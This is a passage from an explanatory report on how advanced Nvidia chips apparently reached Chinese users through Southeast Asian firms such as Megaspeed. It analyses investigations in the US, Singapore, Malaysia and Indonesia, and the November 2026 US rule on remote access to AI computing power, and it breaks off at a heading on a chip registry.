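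This gap doesn't prove that the others left Southeast Asia. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the gap. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

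Megaspeed may have lacked the power to run everything it had bought. At a rated 1,000 watts each, 68,000 Blackwells need about 68 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. In February 2026, the operator Bridge Data Centres told lenders that it had given another customer 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia previously meant for Megaspeed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Losing that space would give Megaspeed an innocent reason to keep chips in storage, but it is also possible that Megaspeed didn't need the space because it had already sold the chips.

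Nobody has published a full count of Megaspeed's chips. The company announced in November 2026 that an American law firm would inventory them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Megaspeed did not disclose how many it owns or what BIS had examined.

Megaspeed may also be linked to the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. Bloomberg traced the rack to a site called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which Megaspeed had pictured in a 2024 investor presentation without saying that it was in China. The firm that acquired the rack says it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the two companies had only ordinary commercial dealings. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips there.

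The serial number came from Chinese loan documents, because the firm had used the rack as collateral (The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). The best evidence of a chip's arrival was therefore held by a Chinese lender and its regulators, who had no duty to report it to the US government.

### Ownership and rented computing power

C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. The purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed were still a Chinese subsidiary, but its owners could have ties to China without the company being one, so the finding does not settle whether the purchases were legal.

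On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, who is now its chairman and chief executive. New York Times reporters who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager told the reporters that most of Megaspeed's directors were based in China. Nvidia's compliance team, however, concluded that a company based outside China owned and operated all of Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders.

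Both accounts could be accurate, because a list of shareholders doesn't show who provided the money. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The contracts that Reuters saw include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, both involving Apex. These contracts amended an existing agreement for computing services, so Apex was apparently paying to use the machines rather than buying them. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

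These contracts offer a lawful explanation for the imports. A large Chinese customer may have paid in advance, and Megaspeed may have bought the chips to serve it from abroad. Megaspeed reported more than $294 million of revenue in its accounts for 2024, up from nothing the year before, according to AP, so at least some of the chips were probably in use. But rental doesn't explain why so many would sit idle, since unused chips earn nothing. The contracts are inconclusive because they don't name the final users, establish that Chinese companies logged in remotely or show any shipment to China.

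### The United States

American officials had good records of the sales. Most of Speedmatrix's chips came from Aivres, a Californian server maker, and at least some left through American ports. A delivery worth $25.4 million flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips because it is an American company. Sales to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia needed no licence until November 2026, so BIS received no application that would have let it question Speedmatrix's plans in advance.

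BIS opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). That September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's site at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. People familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that this worried officials, because some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. But Megaspeed had been receiving large deliveries for only about three months, so the boxed equipment could also have been new servers awaiting installation. The officials had no conclusive evidence of diversion.

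In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. On 24 June BIS agents carried out an end-use check in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the joint statement describes as Megaspeed's chief executive. The servers had gone to Malaysia, so the agents presumably learned more about the company than about its chips. Neither government has published the result.

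Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses sales when a server maker names Megaspeed as the customer. A shipment of Nvidia baseboards still reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The boards may have come from stock that Nvidia had sold earlier.

In October 2025, four months after putting Megaspeed on the "no sell" list, Nvidia said its staff had just visited the company again and found no evidence of diversion. It didn't explain why new orders had stopped. The joint statement doesn't give Nvidia's reasons for the block, and a supplier may stop selling to a customer under investigation without believing that the customer broke the law.

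On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, which is a much lower standard than proof in court. BIS will normally refuse licence applications for sales to these companies. Senator Pete Ricketts complained about how long the listing had taken (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). By Bloomberg's dates, Megaspeed had made most of its purchases 18 months earlier.

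Observers disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks it will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to chips, because the listing lacks a special provision for goods made abroad and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the chips in this case, though less powerful ones could fall outside the rule.

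### Singapore

Singapore's police can charge a company for lying about where goods are going, but not for breaking an American export rule alone. The companies they are investigating bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. To prove that a declaration was false, the police have to show that the servers went on from Malaysia to somewhere else. That evidence is abroad, and K. Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*).

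Singapore's trade records would not help much, because most of what Nvidia bills to customers there is shipped elsewhere. Fortune reported in 2025 that customers billed in Singapore provided about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to the country made up only 1 or 2 per cent.

Singapore's police began their investigation in February 2025. According to a home ministry statement reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June check. The New York Times' sources say that US officials had shared their concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the September 2024 visit. These accounts could both be true if the warning came much later than the visit or did not reach the police. If the ministry is right, Singapore and the United States investigated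 the same company for about four months without sharing information.

In February 2026 the police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Huang had made inaccurate declarations about servers or committed related offences. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, because they believed she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. On paper, she was its managing director only from March to November 2023, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it started.

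The ministry also complained that the server supplier Supermicro had given "limited cooperation". Singapore has repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company since September 2025, but says it has received little. Supermicro says it has answered every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer (The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*). Its claim about Megaspeed doesn't contradict the ministry, whose investigation covers several companies. American prosecutors may have been reluctant to share evidence while they prepared their own case against people linked to Supermicro, but they have not said so.

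Singapore has made more progress in a separate fraud case. Acting on an anonymous tip, police raided 22 places on 26 February 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men over transactions worth about $390 million. Aaron Woon and Alan Wei allegedly assured a supplier that servers would go only to authorised end users. Li Ming allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user of other servers.

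The case has since grown. In 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, and four companies, and added money-laundering charges against Woon, Wei and Lim. Police froze the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (ServerNews' *В Сингапуре обвинили четыре фирмы в контрабанде подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA в Китай*). In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive of two companies, and charged the companies too. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International, one of the accused firms, despite having reason to suspect a crime. The charges now cover five people and six companies, and all remain allegations, with no verdict mentioned in news reports up to late November.

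The sales to Shi's companies may explain why prosecutors could bring these charges but none against Megaspeed. Aperia's officers allegedly told suppliers that the group would use the servers itself. If Aperia then sold them to other firms, prosecutors can use the sales records without finding the servers in China.

### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysian customs officers recorded Speedmatrix's servers as they arrived, and journalists later used those records. But Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so nobody at the trade ministry had to ask what the buyer would do with them. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance American chips, or to move them through Malaysia in transit.

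The date of any shipment would matter for a prosecution. Megaspeed apparently bought most of its chips before mid-May 2025. It would have needed that permit to send some of them abroad in August, but not in June. Lying to Malaysian customs about the shipment would have been an offence even in June.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. On 18 November Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported any, and that the government needed the shipping manifests before it could act (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia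 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

A search of manifests is likely to find only honest exporters, since smugglers can declare servers as something else, as they did with those seized in October. A better test would be to count the chips in Speedmatrix's data centres, which the ministry's officials have already visited, and compare the total with the company's import declarations. In December 2025 Megaspeed cited inspections by the ministry, BIS and Nvidia to support its claim that there was no evidence of illicit transfers. The ministry replied in November 2026 that its visits were routine and that it had never cleared the company.

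The suspicion about Indonesia rests largely on one anonymous official. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) quotes the official as saying that police searched the company's Indonesian unit in early 2026, at the FBI's request, and found racks but no chips. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it went on to China, possibly by private jet. NDTV's summary of the Financial Times describes the racks as stripped of their chips, but in the original account they appeared never to have been unpacked.

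Reuters found records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian unit imported H100s and related parts between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). Megaspeed has an office in Jakarta and rents data centre space about 45 kilometres away. It is unclear whether police searched both. If they searched only the office, finding no chips there would mean very little.

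### Would Malaysia's disclosure plan have helped?

Under the plan Johari announced on 12 November 2026, data centres would report their chip imports, power use, locations and operators. The requirement would cover only chips under US export controls, and the Digital Ministry expects to present a bill to parliament in 2027 (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026)). For now, the trade ministry doesn't have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, because operators have never had to provide them.

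Power figures could reveal a gap as large as the one reported at Megaspeed, but they are much less useful for counting chips exactly. Ten megawatts of rated chip power could mean about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips don't always draw their rated power and that servers contain other equipment. A company could also explain a low electricity bill by saying its chips were still in a warehouse, and officials would then have to go and count them.

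The plan may also put the duty to report on the wrong company. Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers. Its landlords could measure its electricity use, but Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, notes that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Malaysia would get better information if it required importers to report the chips' serial numbers and to report again whenever the chips move. Johari has not said whether the law will require serial numbers or inspections. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November. Officials could probably visit all 55 each year.

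Johari has offered to confirm to American officials, if they ask, what is in Malaysian data centres. In return, he wants the US government to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips in. For servers that leave from American ports, US officials already have the consignee's name on the export declaration.

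## When does renting computing power abroad fall under export controls?

The export declaration for a server bound for Malaysia names the consignee, but a cloud company there can then rent the server to a customer in Beijing. The chip stays in Malaysia, where American rules allow it to be. Because no goods cross a border when the customer logs in, neither country's customs officers record who the customer is. Using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip is called remote access. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover it.

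### Why the controls stopped at the chip

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no controlled item. It took a similar view of letting foreign users run software on American servers, as long as they could not download it.

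This caused little trouble while customers who rented processors could generally have bought them too. After October 2022, a Chinese company could no longer buy an H100 but could still rent one in Singapore. A year later, BIS began to require a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company could no longer buy H100s through a subsidiary in Johor either. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention selling such a company computing time on chips owned by others. Chinese demand moved to neighbouring countries, where data centres bought the hardware and sold computing time.

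### Training data in suitcases

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and planned to train an AI model there and bring the model back to China.

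The company carried the data in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. (At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes takes about 74 days.) Its engineers had already spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard to make abroad.

The Chinese company had first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur. Officials would have found ordinary hard drives in the suitcases and a local firm on the data centre's customer list.

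Much larger companies have done the same more openly. The Independent Singapore's *China's AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved important stages of training their newest language models to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. DeepSeek was an exception, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions tightened. Chinese companies increasingly ran finished models on domestic chips, so they needed foreign data centres mainly for training.

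The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia by its estimate, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The two shares cannot be added because the dates and methods differ, but renting may well have become as important as smuggling.

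It is often hard to tell whether a particular company rented restricted chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from China. If he is right, the companies could have done either.

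### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal would also have let the department restrict some customers' access to American cloud services. National Law Review (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders by Presidents Trump and Biden, the first of which concerned cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting from an American cloud company, but the proposal would not have covered an independent Malaysian company that bought its own servers.

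The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Mint that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, possibly including a ban on access by Chinese companies. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would issue a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*).

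BIS instead issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to prevent customers from using their chips to train Chinese AI models, and advising exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Guidance explains existing rules and cannot create a new licence requirement, so Chinese companies could still do ordinary commercial training abroad. The 10-megawatt threshold was also generous, since that much power could run about 14,000 H100s.

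In 2026 BIS issued further guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for chips sent to companies headquartered in China, even if the recipient was located outside China. But data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Congress had meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the government's authority so that it could restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will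 have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. In November 2026 it acted without it.

### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule?

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 200 servers with H100 chips to a data centre in Osaka. BIS does not require a licence for every such sale to Japan, as it does for some countries. But since 19 November 2026, the seller has needed one if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to certain companies. The rule applies in every country except the United States, because a chip in an American data centre has not been exported.

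These companies, called restricted companies below, are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. The company that the Chinese developer registered in Kuala Lumpur would count as restricted because of its ultimate parent, but somebody would have to check who owned it.

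The rule also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company. If a start-up in Seoul rents chips in Osaka to train a model for a restricted company in Shenzhen, the start-up's use is covered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS's explanation of the rule goes further and includes customers who merely provide AI models to restricted companies. Read literally, this explanation could cover a European software company that rents chips for its own products and has one large client in China.

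Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can have it without being certain. The new rule also requires the server maker to obtain information about the Osaka data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, and to be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

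In the chip smuggling cases, a seller that asked few questions could say that a false end-user certificate had deceived it. The new rule instead gives sellers a reason to ask questions, because a lack of documented checks counts against them. But a seller sees only the data centre's account of its customers, and has no right to inspect the contracts or servers unless it negotiates one.

The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own linked buildings. BIS defines linked data centres as sites connected by physical or digital networks so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

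The rule also applies after the sale. Suppose the Osaka data centre has only Japanese customers when the servers arrive, but signs a contract with a restricted company two years later. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the servers have not moved or changed owner. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought them second-hand. Katten adds that a supplier who ships without a licence must tell the buyer about this requirement in writing.

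BIS will review applications case by case, but it has not published the factors it will consider, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For the most advanced chips, this policy favors renting over buying, which BIS still normally refuses.

### Existing customers and the 2023 rule

Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence they need to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an application is not enough. Operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions". BIS did not explain what happens to an operator whose application is still pending.

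BIS also used the phrase "significant volume" for the services that need a licence by that date, but did not define it. It presumably means more than 12 million TPP, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

More surprisingly, BIS now holds that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China has always covered some rentals. These are rentals in which a restricted company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

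The old and new controls catch different arrangements:

| Data centre | Share used by one restricted company | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 H100s | Licence needed: more than half | No licence needed: under 1 million TPP |
| 20,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s | No licence needed: a quarter | Licence needed: about 79 million TPP |
| 20,000 H100s | 15,000 H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed |

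Under BIS's reading, sales to Megaspeed could have needed a licence if one Chinese customer used most of the computing power, even if Megaspeed was not Chinese and kept every chip in Johor. Sellers may not have known how much each customer used, and BIS had told the industry for years that cloud services were outside its rules. National Law Review likens the announcement to presenting something new as if it had always been there. A court might well be reluctant to punish a company under a reading that BIS had not published when the chips were shipped.

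### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems. These rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a social media feed. The exemption does not cover anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must report to BIS the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has carried out.

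ByteDance, for example, might be able to keep renting thousands of chips in Johor to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot. However, the same servers can do both. A supplier's report describes what the customer has promised, and outsiders could not confirm it without a way to monitor the workloads.

Katten also found that the rule's binding text contradicts the accompanying explanation on data centres serving recommender systems. BIS states in the explanation that these data centres may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, whereas the binding text exempts them without a time limit. The binding text should normally prevail, but Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

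### Licences by country

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has no TPP threshold and does not depend on who will rent the chips, so a hospital in Bangkok needs a licence for a single server. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list.

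Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, and the monthly reports that exporters file instead are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS may therefore hear of a sale a day later or a month later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
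- the final destination and any additional end users
- the detailed control list entry, product name and product code
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date

The list does not include serial numbers, so an officer visiting an American company's data centre in Johor could compare the number of servers with the reports, but would need the manufacturer's records to tell whether they were the machines reported.

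The exemption covers only the country requirement. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance, it needs a licence like any other operator.

BIS treats the United Arab Emirates more favourably. Most transfers of advanced chips there need a licence, but under a policy introduced in July 2026, BIS presumes that it will approve the application. No licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved companies. Legal 500 notes that the new controls on data centres still apply. A company on the approved list could therefore import chips without a licence and still break the rules by renting too many of them to a Chinese customer.

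The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories. A factory now needs a licence to deliver the most advanced of these chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight points out that this also affects designers in friendly countries. An Israeli company, for example, can't qualify as an authorised designer, so it has to stop deliveries unless BIS has already approved it individually.

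### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Measured in H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. At the price in the Earthmade order, they would cost about $27 million. National Law Review has worked out how many units of newer hardware a restricted company could use before crossing the line:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
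|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the diffusion rule counted what a company bought in a year, while the new rule counts what restricted companies can use at a given time.

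To see what a customer could do with 95 servers, suppose it uses all 760 chips for 90 days to train a model. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40 per cent of the H100's top speed of 989 trillion operations a second is a reasonable assumption. There are 86,400 seconds in a day:

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a useful amount, though far below what the largest models need. DeepSeek's V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion word fragments. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per fragment, which puts the training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 760 chips could perform that many in a little over four months.

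Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The same chips would need about 53 years to perform that many operations. Leading developers rarely publish such figures for newer models, but there is little reason to think their largest training runs have become smaller.

The threshold should therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model in a single foreign data centre without a licence. It still leaves ample capacity for training smaller models, adapting existing ones and running scientific simulations. BIS justifies its chip controls largely by the chips' military uses, but a weapons laboratory might never need more than a few hundred chips. The rule is better suited to slowing China's largest AI companies than to keeping computing power from a particular laboratory.

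The threshold is also based on the number of chips rented, regardless of how long the lease runs. A customer can rent 700 H100s indefinitely without reaching it, but would exceed it by renting 1,000 for a weekend.

In the case of the engineers with the suitcases, whether the company exceeded the new limit depends on the type of chip. Three hundred servers with eight chips each contain 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, the company was using about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. If they were A100s, with a TPP of 4,992 each, the total was 11.98 million, just below the limit.

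### A customer with several providers

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies in Malaysia, Japan and Brazil. Each provides about 11 million TPP, for a total of 33 million. The rule probably doesn't apply, because the three data centres share no network and so don't seem to be linked, and none of the companies knows about the others. The developer could perhaps connect the data centres with its own software, and a lawyer could argue that this makes them digitally linked. But a supplier selling servers to one of the companies would have no way of knowing that the developer had done this.

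Splitting the work slows the developer down, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, and this takes much longer between continents than inside one building. Three separate clusters are better suited to three smaller projects. BIS could find such a customer only by comparing information from several providers, and the rule does not require data centres to send BIS their customer lists.

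The opposite case is also unclear. Suppose a cloud company in Osaka has 20 unrelated Chinese customers, each using 40 H100s, for a total of about 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule doesn't settle whether the operator has to add up its customers' computing power. Katten advises operators to track it for each customer group, which would leave these customers far below the limit. If BIS decides that operators must add it up, an ordinary cloud company could need a licence because it has many small Chinese customers, none of whom could train anything large.

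### A reseller

Suppose a reseller in Singapore leases 2,000 H100s in Osaka and rents half of them to a developer in Shanghai. The rule covers this, at least on paper, because it includes access through an intermediary. The data centre has to ask the reseller about its customers, and the server maker has to ask the data centre. If the reseller refuses to name them, the data centre can't provide enough information, and the server maker has to resolve the doubt before it can ship.

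Operators will probably have to change their contracts to get this information. Katten recommends banning resale to restricted companies and reserving the right to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract. Resellers may resist, since an operator that knows who their customers are could undercut them on price.

A reseller that lies is a harder problem. The smuggling cases include false end users, and a false customer for computing time is easier to invent because there is no delivery address to visit. Ownership on paper can also mislead. The licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but BIS expects checks to cover control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight reads this as broadening who counts as a parent. That would let investigators consider more evidence in a case like Megaspeed's, but an honest supplier would have to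 judge facts that even journalists with leaked documents have struggled to establish.

### Chips from outside the United States

The rule can still apply when a data centre buys its servers from a foreign company. BIS usually exempts foreign products that contain a small share of American parts, but it has removed that exemption where the seller knows of a prohibited use. It also still has jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip designed in Europe and made in Taiwan could be covered.

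Chinese chips are the most important exception, though American rules can still apply to them. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking US export controls. But if a factory made a chip without American technology, BIS would have no controlled item on which to base its authority, so a Malaysian data centre full of such chips could serve any number of Chinese customers.

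The rule may therefore push customers towards Huawei. How many will switch depends on how good the alternatives are. In late 2025 Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips for training, partly because of its software, according to The Independent Singapore. Companies that have to move their training away from Nvidia will lose time at first, but in the longer run Chinese chipmakers would gain customers and experience they might not otherwise have had.

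### Arguments over the rule

Supporters argue that because chips are restricted for what they can compute, it made little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it use the same one remotely. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a report cited by The Vanguard USA. The supporters' best evidence is the estimate that China already gets about a quarter of its computing power through remote access, because a gap that large weakens all other US efforts to restrict sales.

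Rented chips are arguably less dangerous than smuggled ones. The United States can cut off a customer in Johor through the operator, but it can't recover a server smuggled to Shenzhen. If Chinese companies can't rent, some will try harder to smuggle. The licensing policy may partly address this, since BIS can approve a rental and attach conditions to it, but the policy loses that advantage if BIS approves very few rentals.

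The computing industry complains mainly about cost and uncertainty. A server maker that used to screen its own customer must now collect information about hundreds of tenants, and an operator in Germany with no Chinese customers still has to prove that it has none. In 2025 the Trump administration said it was dropping the diffusion rule because of the burden on Nvidia and other companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, repeatedly argued that letting the company sell more chips in China would benefit the United States.

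WilmerHale raises a more basic doubt about whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. The law lets BIS control exports and transfers of items, and BIS had maintained for 17 years that cloud computing was neither. The part that applies to sellers seems fairly safe, because a server is physically shipped abroad and BIS often makes exports conditional on how the buyer will use them. The part that applies to existing data centres is weaker, because a chip that stays in the same rack with the same owner has not obviously been transferred. WilmerHale also notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The Remote Access Security Act would probably settle the question of BIS's authority.

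BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about issuing it. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* said the rule had clearly been rushed and contained drafting errors. They also pointed out that Chinese companies can still rent data centres in the United States. This is a strange gap in a rule about remote access, although American officials can investigate a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor.

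The rule's timing also invites suspicion. The Commerce Department released it on the day President Trump left for a trip to China that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report from that day, notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The department was under pressure at the time over claims that it had ignored smuggling. The rule may still be a good one, but companies may wonder whether it will survive the next trade agreement.

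Governments in Southeast Asia have the most to lose. Most analysts expect Malaysia to suffer more than its neighbours, because it has gained the most from building data centres, many of them for Chinese customers. Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 facilities. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects slower investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to see how BIS rules on licences. Demand from local businesses and governments should keep some construction going.

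These governments can also fairly object that renting out computing power breaks none of their own laws. A Malaysian company now needs Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer from Malaysia, while an American company can serve one from Virginia without permission. China may also retaliate, and analysts fear this could damage its trade truce with the United States.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Existing data centres need their licences four weeks later, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will clarify what counts as a significant volume.

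## Could AI chips and data centres be declared and verified internationally?

No treaty requires states to declare AI chips, and BIS has no list of where exported chips are now. Its licence files and export records show the quantities and buyers at the time of shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS requires these logs only from a small group of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must also report twice a year. Most proposals for wider verification would extend similar requirements to every advanced chip.

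### A registry of chips

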